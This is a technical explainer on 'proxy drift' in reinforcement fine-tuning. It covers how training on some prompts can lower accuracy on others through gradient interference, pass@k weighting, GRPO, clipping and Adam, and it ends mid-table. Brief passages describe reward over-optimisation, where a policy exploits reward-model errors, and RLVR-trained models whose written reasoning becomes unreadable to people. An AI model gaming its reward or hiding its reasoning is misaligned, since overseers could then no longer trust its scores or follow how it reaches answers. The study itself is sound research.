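# Proxy drift in reinforcement fine-tuning: how training on some prompts can lower the same objective on others

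## What reinforcement fine-tuning optimises, and how the objective can fall on other prompts

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text. The developer has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies and academic groups use the method to improve models at mathematics and programming and to fit their behaviour to human preferences. The same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produce the answers to every prompt, so an adjustment that helps on one prompt also changes the answers to others and can make them better or worse.

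This sharing can lead to proxy drift, a failure in which training raises the reward on the prompts it uses, as weighted by the algorithm, while the same reward falls on prompts that were left out or given less weight. The name is descriptive, not an established technical term. Researchers who study the failure or its causes mostly use the terms prompt interference, negative interference or, in older work on reinforcement learning, ray interference.

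### The training loop

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the common algorithms to four steps. A program draws prompts from a corpus. The model generates several responses to each prompt. An external source, either people or an automatic checker, labels the responses good or bad. An update then uses those labels to change the model's parameters. The loop repeats with the updated model, so the model keeps producing its own training examples.

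In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy: for each prompt x, a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y. The reward r(x, y) is the score of a response, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The success probability p(x) is then the chance that a single sampled response to x earns the reward. For M sampled responses, Davis and Recht write the update as

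θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response yᵢ fastest. The advantage Zᵢ sets how far to move along that direction, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. If the model never succeeds on a prompt, the update has no correct response to reinforce.

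*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for reinforcement fine-tuning in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer.

Much of the work on RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each response against the other responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets two answers right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage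 of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes no reward gradient to that step, although updates from other prompts still change the model's behaviour on it.

GRPO also clips the update. Once the probability of a sampled token (a word or piece of a word) has moved past a set ratio in the direction that the advantage favours, the objective gives no incentive to move it further. Many versions also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current policy's probabilities are from those of a frozen reference copy. The usual reason for it, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the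 reward model's errors. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. This reason is weaker when a program checks the answers, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large recent runs that dropped the penalty. According to a derivation in *The Path Not Taken* (2025), clipping still bounds the size of a step in such runs, at least while steps are small.

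The KL penalty and clipping offer little protection on prompts outside the training set. GRPO averages the KL term over the training questions and estimates it from responses to those questions. Clipping also applies only to those sampled responses. Both restrain the policy on other prompts only indirectly, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt.

### The full objective and the sampled objective

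Suppose a developer cares about accuracy on some population of prompts D, such as the problems in a competition archive or the questions that users of a tutoring service send. The full objective is the average success probability over that population:

J_D = average of p(x) over prompts x drawn from D

This is ordinary accuracy, also called pass@1, when the model has one attempt per prompt. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independently sampled responses is correct, which for a single prompt equals 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ. A problem that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@8 of about 57%.

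Training seldom raises J_D itself. It works with a limited collection of prompts S, and the choice of advantages decides how much each prompt counts. Davis and Recht prove that with rewards of 0 and 1 the usual update rules climb, on average, an objective of the form

J_S = average of h(p(x)) over prompts x drawn from S

where h is an increasing function that depends on the advantages. The plainest rule gives a correct response an advantage of 1 and a wrong one 0, and for it h(p) is simply p. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its correct responses alone, has an h close to log p. For GRPO, h is close to the arcsine of the square root of p.

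By the chain rule, the gradient of h(p(x)) is the slope h′(p(x)) times the gradient of p(x), so the slope acts as a weight on each prompt. When h(p) = log p, the slope is 1/p, so a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets nine times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. The sampled objective, J_S, can therefore differ from the full objective in its prompts, its weights, or both.

The practical effect of the weights is less clear than the algebra. Davis and Recht note that with a single question, every increasing h gives the same optimisation problem. They also argue that h would make no difference to a policy flexible enough to reach the global maximum, because for every h that maximum is a model that answers each question in the corpus correctly with certainty. This is a fair point about where training could end up, but it leaves open what happens along the way, in runs that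 stop far short of perfect accuracy, and it covers only questions in the corpus. Davis and Recht say the practical effects of rescaling are hard to guess when there are several questions.

### Defining the drift

Proxy drift is defined for a stated set of prompts T and two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier and later in training. It has occurred on T if J_S is higher at the later checkpoint but the average of p(x) over T is lower. The drift is overall if T is the whole reference distribution D, so that the full objective falls. It is partial if T is only part of D and the full objective still rises.

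The same pair of checkpoints can show partial or overall drift, depending on D. Suppose training on algebra raises accuracy on algebra from 50% to 70% and lowers accuracy on geometry from 60% to 40%. If D is 80% algebra and 20% geometry, J_D rises from 52% to 64% and the drift is partial. If D is 40% algebra and 60% geometry, J_D falls from 56% to 52% and the drift is overall. A claim of drift is therefore ambiguous unless it names the reference distribution.

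Published results also depend on this choice. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that overall pass@128 declined during prolonged training on hard problems, mainly through forgetting on problems that the base model could already solve. But pass@128 rose steadily on the problems that the base model had failed every time.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measured a case of overall drift. They trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters to raise pass@8 and tested it on 500 prompts held out of training. Over 500 steps, averaged across five runs, held-out pass@8 rose from 83.80% to 85.45% while pass@1 fell from 70.07% to 67.67%. The sampled objective is pass@8 on the training problems, and the held-out figure stands in for it. Because both held-out numbers come from the same responses to the same problems, they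 can only have moved in opposite directions because the two measures weight the problems differently. Barakat and colleagues trace the fall in pass@1 to prompt interference, the effect that a training step improving one prompt has on the success probability of another.

Partial drift is easier to find, but also easier to see when it isn't there. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, used GRPO to train a model that reads images and text, and counted the validation problems it had once solved but now got wrong. Accuracy rose for roughly 100 steps and then levelled off, while the number of lost problems kept rising. They also revisited training prompts for which every sampled response had been correct. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (about 21%), the model gave a mixture of right and wrong responses.

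The second figure is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. With eight responses per prompt, the default in these experiments, a model with a constant 97% chance of success on each response would produce mixed groups about as often. Some prompts enter the mastered set by luck, so later failures on them need not mean that the model got worse. Qin and colleagues provide firmer evidence by reviewing the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell behind that of the prompts with immediate review. Chance errors at a constant rate would not produce a gap that widens with time. To support a claim of partial drift, researchers need to choose T on grounds other than the model's past success on it, or measure the earlier checkpoint again after choosing T.

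Training on a narrow set of prompts does not always cause drift, either. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, and scores rose on those two and on every other benchmark in its evaluation, including Chinese-language ones. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO raised the accuracy of single sampled responses from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, depending on the training prompts. Updates to shared parameters can improve performance on other prompts as well as reduce it. Benchmark averages like these cannot rule out drift on some group of problems within a benchmark.

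### How it differs from overfitting, a faulty reward and mere change

The invented percentages below show four possible outcomes of a training run that starts at 40% on every measure. The last column gives the score from a careful independent judgement of the same held-out answers.

| Outcome | Reward on training prompts | Same reward on held-out prompts | Judged quality on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
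| Growing gap, no drift | 40 → 80 | 40 → 55 | 40 → 55 |
| Proxy drift | 40 → 80 | 40 → 32 | 40 → 32 |
| Reward over-optimisation | 40 → 80 | 40 → 75 | 40 → 30 |
| Mere change in the policy | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 |

The held-out reward has risen, so there is no drift, though many practitioners would call the growing gap overfitting because the model ends 25 points better on the prompts it trained on than on the rest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the word more narrowly, for a model that memorises its training examples, so that accuracy on the same measure improves on them and degrades on held-out data. Overfitting in this sense counts as proxy drift on the held-out set. Drift is broader because it requires neither memorisation nor unseen prompts. Reward can fall on a training prompt the model has already mastered while other prompts drive the updates,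 and weights alone can make J_S and J_D move in opposite directions on the same set of problems.

Reward over-optimisation, by contrast, happens because the reward is a faulty measure of quality. The measured reward keeps rising, even on new prompts, while the quality it was meant to represent falls. Proxy drift can occur even with a perfect checker. In writing on RLHF, "proxy" usually means the reward model's score as a substitute for what users want, but in "proxy drift" it means the sampled objective, a substitute for the full objective under the same reward.

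The last row of the table describes a policy that has changed without gaining or losing reward. Its responses may be longer or in another style, and its KL divergence from the starting model may be large. Such changes can matter for other reasons. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning departs from ordinary language, sometimes so far that people cannot read it, because RLVR rewards only the final answer. This change in how the model reaches its answers counts as proxy drift only if correct answers become rarer on some stated set of prompts.

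"Drift" has another technical use that could be confused with this one. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate a response by refining noise or masked text instead of writing it word by word. The exact log-probability of a response is generally intractable for these models, so some training methods use a lower bound on it instead. The bound can diverge from the true log-probability, which makes the gradient used in training diverge from the true gradient of the expected reward. *DiPOD* calls this "double drift". The proxy here is an estimate of a probability, and its error can harm training on the prompts being used, even if there is only one.

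## Why a step that helps some prompts can hurt others

When a small training step changes the shared parameters, the prompts' gradients determine which success probabilities rise and which fall.

### The effect of one prompt's step on another

Let ∇p(x) be the gradient of the success probability on prompt x. Suppose training takes a step of size η along it, from θ to θ + η∇p(x). A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats each success probability as a straight line over the length of the step, gives the change on another prompt x′:

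change in p(x′) ≈ η · ⟨∇p(x), ∇p(x′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. Barakat and colleagues write this inner product as κ(x, x′), a kernel (a measure of similarity between pairs of inputs). Two prompts interfere positively or negatively depending on its sign.

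Suppose a model has two parameters and is given three equally likely prompts, A, B and C. The gradient of the success probability is (1, 0) for both A and B, and (−1, 0.5) for C. A step of 0.1 times C's gradient raises C's success probability by 0.1 × 1.25, or 12.5 percentage points. The same step lowers the success probabilities of A and B by 10 points each, so average accuracy falls by 2.5 points.

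The kernel is symmetric, so a step of 0.1 along A's gradient would likewise lower C by 10 points. Negative interference is therefore a property of the pair rather than of either prompt alone.

Training on other prompts tends to change a prompt's success rate p(x) less when that rate is close to 0% or 100%. This is because the length of ∇p(x) is at most G√(p(1 − p)), where G is the typical size of the gradient of a response's log-probability. This bound is a fifth as large at 99% success as at 50%. A nearly mastered prompt therefore tends to lose accuracy slowly at first, and faster after its success rate has begun to fall.

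### Where negative interference comes from

Because ∇p(x) is built from correct responses, κ(x, x′) averages over pairs of correct responses, one to each prompt. It is negative when changes that make correct answers to x more likely tend to make correct answers to x′ less likely. The simplest cause is a pair of prompts that the model represents similarly but that need different answers. Barakat and colleagues give a toy case in which a policy chooses between two answers based on two numerical features. One prompt has features (1, −0.1), the other has (1, 0.1), and their correct answers are opposite. The feature vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, but the gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.98.

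*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, January 2026) suggests how something similar could happen in a language model. It uses a kernel to work out how training on one text changes the log-probabilities of the tokens that could follow another. This kernel compares positions in texts, so it is finer than κ. A language model turns the text so far into a feature vector and multiplies it by a large matrix, the classifier, to score every possible next token. One component of the kernel, the representation component, is the inner product of the feature vectors at the two positions and comes from changes to the classifier. The other, the gradient component, comes from changes to the rest of the network.

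When the model receives a positive reward for a response containing a certain token, and the feature vectors of that response and another text have a positive inner product, the representation component also raises that token most in the other text, regardless of which continuation is correct there. Tomihari found mean cosine similarities between features of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. The lowest values were also positive, at 0.25 and 0.04 respectively.

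Tomihari uses this to explain why models become more confident during reinforcement fine-tuning. Most sampled tokens already have high probability under the model, and rewarding them sharpens its predictions across many texts. Sharpening should help on prompts where the model's most likely answer is right and hurt where it is wrong. This is an inference, because the analysis tracks token probabilities rather than success on other prompts, and the gradient component may offset the representation component. The analysis does show that similar features do not guarantee positive interference.

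### The agreement score and the covariance identity

To find the effect of a step on the full objective J, average the kernel over the reference distribution. The result is the agreement score of prompt x:

a(x) = average of κ(x, x′) over x′ = ⟨∇p(x), ∇J⟩

A small step of size η along x's gradient changes J by about η · a(x). In the example, ∇J is the mean of the three gradients, (1/3, 1/6), and the agreement scores are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and −1/4 for C. Multiplying C's score by the step size of 0.1 gives the 2.5-point fall found above.

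A prompt's score includes its own gain. C contributes +1.25/3 to its own score, and A and B together contribute −2/3. With thousands of prompts, a prompt's own gain has little effect on its score, so the sign depends almost entirely on how the step affects the other prompts.

Training rarely follows one prompt's gradient alone. Let w(x) ≥ 0 be the weight on each prompt, with w(x) = 0 for prompts left out, so that the step follows the average of w(x)∇p(x). Write E for an average over the reference distribution. The change in J is then η times the inner product of ∇J with this weighted average, which equals η · E[w·a]. By the definition of covariance, E[w·a] = E[w]·E[a] + cov(w, a). The mean agreement score E[a] is the inner product of ∇J with itself, ‖∇J‖². Therefore:

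change in J ≈ η · E[w·a] = η · ( E[w]·‖∇J‖² + cov(w, a) )

The first term in the brackets is never negative. The covariance is negative when prompts with low agreement scores tend to get high weights. The full objective falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the first term.

In February 2026 Barakat and colleagues proved this identity (their Proposition 4.1) for the weights that pass@k training gives to prompts. Their derivation doesn't depend on those particular weights, so the identity holds for any non-negative weights, including those that follow from the objectives of Davis and Recht. Reweighting can therefore lower J at first order only if at least one prompt has a negative agreement score, meaning that it conflicts with the average.

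For the earlier example, with weights of 1 on A, 1 on B and w on C, the table gives the change in each success probability, in percentage points, after a step of size 0.1.

| Weight on C | A and B, each | C | Average of all three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.3 | −2.5 | +1.4 | Partial drift on C |
| 1.8 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 | No drift |
| 2.4 | −1.3 | +3.3 | +0.2 | Partial drift on A and B |
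| 4 | −6.7 | +10.0 | −1.1 | Overall drift |

The sampled objective rises in every row because the step follows that objective's gradient. A and B lose accuracy when w exceeds 2, and the average falls when w exceeds 8/3 (about 2.67). Even with equal weights, in the first row, C loses 2.5 points because A and B together contribute more to the step than C does.

J falls only if the correlation between weights and agreement scores is below −E[w]·‖∇J‖² / (σ_w·σ_a), so a negative correlation alone is not enough for overall drift. This threshold, which Barakat and colleagues also derive, comes from dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations. In the example, the correlation is −1 whenever C has the largest weight. With w = 4, the threshold is −0.71, so J falls. With w = 2.4, the weights vary too little to overcome the common gain. The threshold is then −1.12, and J cannot fall because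 a correlation cannot be below −1.

### Several rewards in one score

A similar covariance appears when developers combine several rewards, such as accuracy and brevity, into one score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse a step that raises the probability of each response y to prompt x in proportion to exp(η·s(x, y)), where s is the combined score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. They prove that the expected value of an individual reward r changes by

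η · average over prompts of cov(r, s) + terms of order η²

Their covariance is taken over the responses to a single prompt, while the covariance in the identity for J is taken over prompts. Suppose a model answers a problem half the time with a long correct solution and half the time with a short wrong one. If the score weights accuracy by 0.4 and brevity by 0.6, the correct solution scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. The covariance between accuracy and score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05, so accuracy falls by about 0.05η.

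This failure can occur with a single prompt, and it isn't proxy drift, because training raises a different reward from the one that falls. If there is only one reward, s equals r and the covariance becomes the variance of r, which can't be negative. For rewards of 0 and 1, this variance is p(1 − p). In the step Lu and Jiang analyse, each prompt's response probabilities move independently, so a single reward cannot fall on any prompt. Proxy drift requires shared parameters, which their formula for this step leaves out.

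The two effects can occur together in a real model, where several rewards compete and prompts share parameters. Lu and Jiang trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On some models, common ways of combining the rewards quickly lowered accuracy while improving conciseness and clarity, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three. The covariance condition describes a single step and does not explain this difference between models. In a separate analysis, Lu and Jiang attribute it to the models' geometry.

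### Why uniform sampling is harmless on average

Suppose each step uses one prompt, chosen independently and uniformly at random from A, B and C, and gives it a weight of 1. There is a two-thirds chance that the prompt is A or B, in which case a step of 0.1 raises average accuracy by 3.3 points. There is a one-third chance that it is C, in which case the same step lowers average accuracy by 2.5 points. The expected change is a gain of 1.4 points, the same as for a step that uses all three prompts at once.

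This holds for any set of gradients. Under uniform weights, the covariance is zero and E[w] is 1, so the expected first-order change is η·‖∇J‖², which is never negative. A batch can still lower the full objective by chance, but later batches should more than make up for it. "Uniform" here means drawing prompts in proportion to the reference distribution and giving each the same weight in the update. GRPO can meet the first condition but fail the second, because dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts.

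For plain gradient steps, lasting overall drift therefore needs one of three further conditions.

Training on a fixed subset of prompts can lower average accuracy across all prompts. If training uses C alone, for example, every step lowers it. A random subset is safer at the start because its average gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇J. After the first step, the parameters depend on which prompts were in the subset, so its average gradient is generally no longer unbiased. Drawing a new random subset at each step avoids this problem.

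Uneven weights can have the same effect when they correlate strongly enough with disagreement, as in the last row of the table. Drawing prompts uniformly doesn't average this out, because the expected step itself is biased.

A step can also be too large for the straight-line approximation to hold. If L is the fastest rate at which ∇J can change as the parameters move, a step ηd changes J by at least η⟨∇J, d⟩ − (L/2)·η²·‖d‖². Lu and Jiang use the same bound for each of their rewards. A step along ∇J is certain to raise J if η is below 2/L. In the three-prompt example, the squared length of a single prompt's gradient averages 1.08, against 0.14 for ∇J. With one prompt per batch, the bound therefore guarantees an expected gain only if η is below about 0.26/L. Larger batches raise this limit. Late in training, ∇J may be close to zero while individual prompts still have sizeable gradients, so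 noise can outweigh the first-order gain unless the steps shrink.

The approximation also limits what a measured conflict can predict. A negative value of E[w·a] at one checkpoint predicts a loss from the next small step, but a long decline requires the conflict to persist. Barakat and colleagues point out that weights and agreement scores both change with the policy, so accuracy may stabilise or recover after a period of conflict.

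### What clipping changes

The derivation assumes that the parameters move along the weighted gradient, but training code usually modifies that gradient before applying it. In general, a step lowers J to first order if the actual update has a negative inner product with ∇J.

GRPO takes its clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch of responses for several updates. On the first update, the policy is still the one that produced the responses, so there is nothing to clip. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) proves that this first update follows the true gradient when the averages are exact, and that the error in later updates grows at most in proportion to the distance the parameters have moved since sampling. The proof uses a simplified, symmetric clipping rule and no KL penalty.

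*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that, with small enough steps, GRPO's expected update with clipping leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the expected update without clipping does. In its numerical runs, clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, but every run still converged to the policy that the expected update without clipping leaves unchanged.

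These results describe where training can settle. Before then, clipping can still bias the direction of the update, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes. Clipping removes the contributions of some tokens and keeps others, so what remains of a prompt's contribution may not be a multiple of ∇p(x). In that case, a single weight per prompt no longer describes the step. According to Lu and Jiang, a predicted gain survives clipping if the part of the gradient that clipping removes is small relative to the margin of the gain.

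Many training programs also clip the length of the whole gradient when it exceeds a threshold. Clipping the exact gradient of the full objective shortens the step without changing its direction, but clipping gradients from random batches also changes the average direction. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) shows that the resulting bias can remain no matter how small the steps are.

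Clipping gradients by length can make training lower average accuracy even when prompts are sampled uniformly. Suppose a model has one parameter, and three equally likely prompts have gradients of 3, −1 and −1. The mean is +1/3, so raising the parameter raises average accuracy. If each batch holds one prompt and the clipping threshold is 1, the gradients become 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −1/3. Training now lowers average accuracy because clipping has cut the gradient of the only prompt with a positive agreement score to a third of its length. According to *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026), the average clipped step still points in a direction that raises the objective if the threshold is large enough relative to the noise in the gradients. Larger batches help by reducing that noise.

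### What adaptive optimisers change

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, known as momentum, and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Adam therefore takes larger steps, relative to the gradient, for parameters whose past gradients were small.

If these scaling factors were fixed, they would only multiply each term in the inner products by a positive factor for its parameter, and uniform sampling would still raise J on average. But they could change the threshold for harm. In the three-prompt example, the first parameter has larger gradients, so Adam shrinks movement along it relative to the second, where C agrees with the average. With no momentum, one prompt per batch and settled running averages, the weight at which C starts to lower average accuracy rises from 2.67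 to about 4.2. With other gradients, the threshold could fall.

The factors depend on the current gradient, which enters the running average that scales it. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) constructed a case in which this reverses the direction of training. One parameter can range from −1 to 1. The gradient of the loss is a number greater than 2 on every third step and −1 on the other two, so reducing the total loss means moving the parameter to −1. But the large gradient also enlarges its own divisor, so the step it produces is smaller than the two opposite steps combined. Adam ends at +1, the worst point in the range. Reddi and colleagues prove that similar failures can occur with random sampling, and that plain gradient descent avoids this one. Uniform sampling alone therefore does not guarantee that the full objective rises under Adam.

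How much this matters in practice depends on Adam's settings. When the large gradient is 3, the example's running average of squared gradients keeps only 10% of its old value at each step, compared with a common setting of 95% for language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, observe that Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing the settings, whereas practitioners tune the settings to a given problem. They prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges to points where the gradient is zero, or to their neighbourhood, if the running average has a long enough memory. Larger batches shorten the memory it needs.

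*Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) shows that a failing example exists for any batch smaller than the full data set. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the example is again chosen after the batch size. But their guarantee may not hold in reinforcement fine-tuning, because it assumes a fixed set of losses, and a policy in training keeps changing the responses it learns from.

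*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies noisy rewards in RLVR, similarly cautions that clipping and Adam's scaling can prevent a reversed expected gradient from reversing the change in the parameters. E[w·a] calculated from raw gradients is therefore only a diagnostic. To predict the effect of a particular step, researchers would need to take the inner product of ∇J with the optimiser's actual update.

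Some evidence suggests that Adam's scaling matters less in RLVR than elsewhere. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has neither momentum nor scaling by parameter. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.0% after SGD and 69.5% after AdamW. A smaller Qwen model averaged 56.8% after SGD and 58.2% after AdamW. The standard deviation of Adam's divisor across parameters was also about 22 times lower in RLVR than in supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. However, the divisors were smaller overall in RLVR, and Adam's effect depends on the ratios between them, so the lower standard deviation is weaker evidence than it seems.

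The benchmark averages are better evidence that plain gradient steps can work, but they don't show that the two optimisers have the same effect on each prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter model, SGD changed about 0.01% of the parameters and AdamW about 9%. Updates that different could produce the same average score even if they helped and hurt performance on different problems.

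## Objectives that weight prompts by difficulty: pass@k and GRPO

Training a model on pass@k can lower its pass@1, even though the two rise together on any single prompt. If p is the probability of success on a prompt, pass@1 is p and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which increases with p. Barakat and colleagues attribute the drop to averaging over prompts. Each prompt's pass@k gradient is its pass@1 gradient multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the prompt's difficulty. This gives hard prompts more weight in the average, and when their gradients conflict with those of the other prompts, the averaged update can lower pass@1.

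### The weight that pass@k gives a prompt

By the chain rule, the gradient of pass@k on a prompt x is

k(1 − p(x))ᵏ⁻¹ · ∇p(x)

The factor in front of ∇p(x) is the prompt weight. A correct response affects pass@k only if the other k − 1 responses are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. The weight also includes a factor of k because any of the k responses could be the correct one.

Pass@1 gives every prompt a weight of 1. Pass@8 gives a weight of about 3.8 to a prompt the model solves 10% of the time, 0.06 to one it solves half the time, and less than a millionth to one it solves 90% of the time. Only prompts the model solves less than about 26% of the time get more weight under pass@8 than under pass@1.

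*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows how to follow this gradient using n sampled responses, where n is at least k. Each correct response receives a credit of k/n. Each wrong response receives k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other responses, picked at random, include a correct one. Suppose k is 2 and the model answers a problem eight times. If one answer is right, it receives 0.25 and each wrong answer receives about 0.04, so the update favours the right answer. If seven are right, the single wrong answer also receives 0.25, because any other answer picked with it would be right. The update then doesn't favour right answers over wrong ones, which is how pass@k training neglects problems that the model mostly solves.

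In the earlier example with prompts A, B and C, suppose the success probabilities are 0.8 for A and B and 0.1 for C, the prompt that conflicts with the other two. Pass@2 gives A and B a weight of 0.4 each and C a weight of 1.8, which is 4.5 times as much. Average accuracy falls once C has more than 8/3 times the weight of A or B, so a small step on pass@2 lowers pass@1. For pass@k the ratio is 4.5ᵏ⁻¹, which is about 37,000 at k = 8.

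### How large k must be, and how small the step

Barakat and colleagues prove that pass@k and pass@1 must conflict once k is large enough, provided that the conflicting prompts are also the hard ones. Their result makes these assumptions:

- A share of at least q of the prompts has an agreement score of −m or lower, for some positive m.
- The model solves each of those prompts with probability at most ε, and every other prompt with probability at least δ, where δ is larger than ε.
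- The gradient of a response's log-probability has a mean squared length of at most G² on every prompt.

The two gradients then conflict for every k above

k* = 1 + log[(1 − q)G² / (qm)] / log[(1 − ε) / (1 − δ)]

The conflicting prompts have at least ((1 − ε)/(1 − δ))ᵏ⁻¹ times the weight of the others. This ratio grows exponentially with k, so it eventually outweighs any advantage the other prompts have in number or in agreement.

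The threshold is conservative. For A, B and C, the smallest G² consistent with the example is about 13.9, which gives a k* of about 4.1. The theorem therefore guarantees a conflict only from k = 5, although a direct calculation shows that one already occurs at k = 2. The threshold is higher than necessary because the proof allows the agreement scores of A and B to be as high as G², but they are only 1/3.

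The separation between ε and δ is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, and Barakat and colleagues say it may not always hold. Some hard prompts may agree with the average, and some conflicting prompts may be easy. For very large k, the hardest prompts the model can still solve dominate the pass@k gradient. If those prompts agree with the average, raising k makes a conflict less likely.

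A conflict between gradients guarantees a loss only for a small enough step. Let W₋ be the contribution of the strongly conflicting prompts to the average pass@k weight, and W₊ the contribution of all the others. Let d = mW₋ − G²W₊, and let F bound the average size of the second derivatives of the log-probability. If d is positive, a single step of size η along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1 and raises pass@k whenever η is below both

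2d / (k²G²(G² + F)) and 1 / (k²G² + kF)

The guarantee that pass@1 falls covers all sufficiently small steps, so lowering the learning rate would slow the loss without reversing it. Larger steps may or may not lower pass@1.

### Gradient measurements on easy and hard problems

To look for the conflict in real models, Barakat and colleagues measured gradients in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without training either model further. They drew 2,000 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, sampled 32 responses per problem, and kept only the very hard and very easy problems. In the main setting for the Llama model, they kept 86 problems with a success rate below 10% and 464 with a rate above 85%. They then estimated each kept problem's weight and its agreement score with the average gradient of the kept problems.

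The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. In the Llama model, the mean agreement score was +0.0028 before weighting, and the mean of weight times agreement score was −0.0011. This weighted mean was negative for every combination of difficulty thresholds tested. In the Qwen model, with 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones, the unweighted mean was +0.030 and the weighted mean was −0.274. The unweighted mean equals the squared length of the average gradient and cannot be negative, so its positive sign is not evidence of anything. The new information is the negative sign on the hard problems.

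That sign depends partly on the filter. The weights that Barakat and colleagues report for hard problems, roughly 12, 4 and 1, match those of problems solved once, twice or three times in 32 attempts when k = 32. At that k, a problem solved half the time has a weight of about 0.00000001, so leaving out such problems hardly changes the pass@k gradient. Leaving them out can substantially change the pass@1 gradient, though, because a prompt's gradient can be longest when its success probability is near 50%. With all 2,000 problems included, the average pass@1 gradient might point in another direction, and the hard problems might no longer conflict with it.

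The gradient estimates are also noisy for the problems that carry most of the weight. Of the 86 hard problems, 38 had only one correct response, so each one's gradient estimate depends on that response alone. Those 38 problems carry over three-quarters of the total weight.

In a second measurement, on programming problems, Barakat and colleagues found negative interference in 5.6% of problem pairs from the HumanEval benchmark with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and in 23.3% of pairs among 60 problems from the MBPP benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had solved both problems in the most negative HumanEval pair on every attempt. If its true success probability on both were 1, both gradients would be zero, so much of that pair's apparent conflict may be sampling error.

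The MATH measurement also covers only parameters in the final hidden layer. Changes elsewhere in the network could strengthen the conflict or cancel it. On its own, the study shows that the conflict can appear under conditions chosen to bring it out, but it doesn't show how common the conflict is in ordinary training.

### Five training runs on pass@8

The pass@8 training experiment introduced earlier used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and did not filter problems by difficulty. For each of the five runs, Barakat and colleagues picked 2,000 training problems at random from about 12,000. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it, with about 2.6 million parameters in total. At five checkpoints they sampled 32 responses to each of the 500 held-out problems and used the responses to estimate accuracy and gradients. The table gives averages over the five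 runs. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients is negative when they conflict.

| Training step | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07% | 83.80% | +0.032 |
| 125 | 69.79% | 84.48% | −0.066 |
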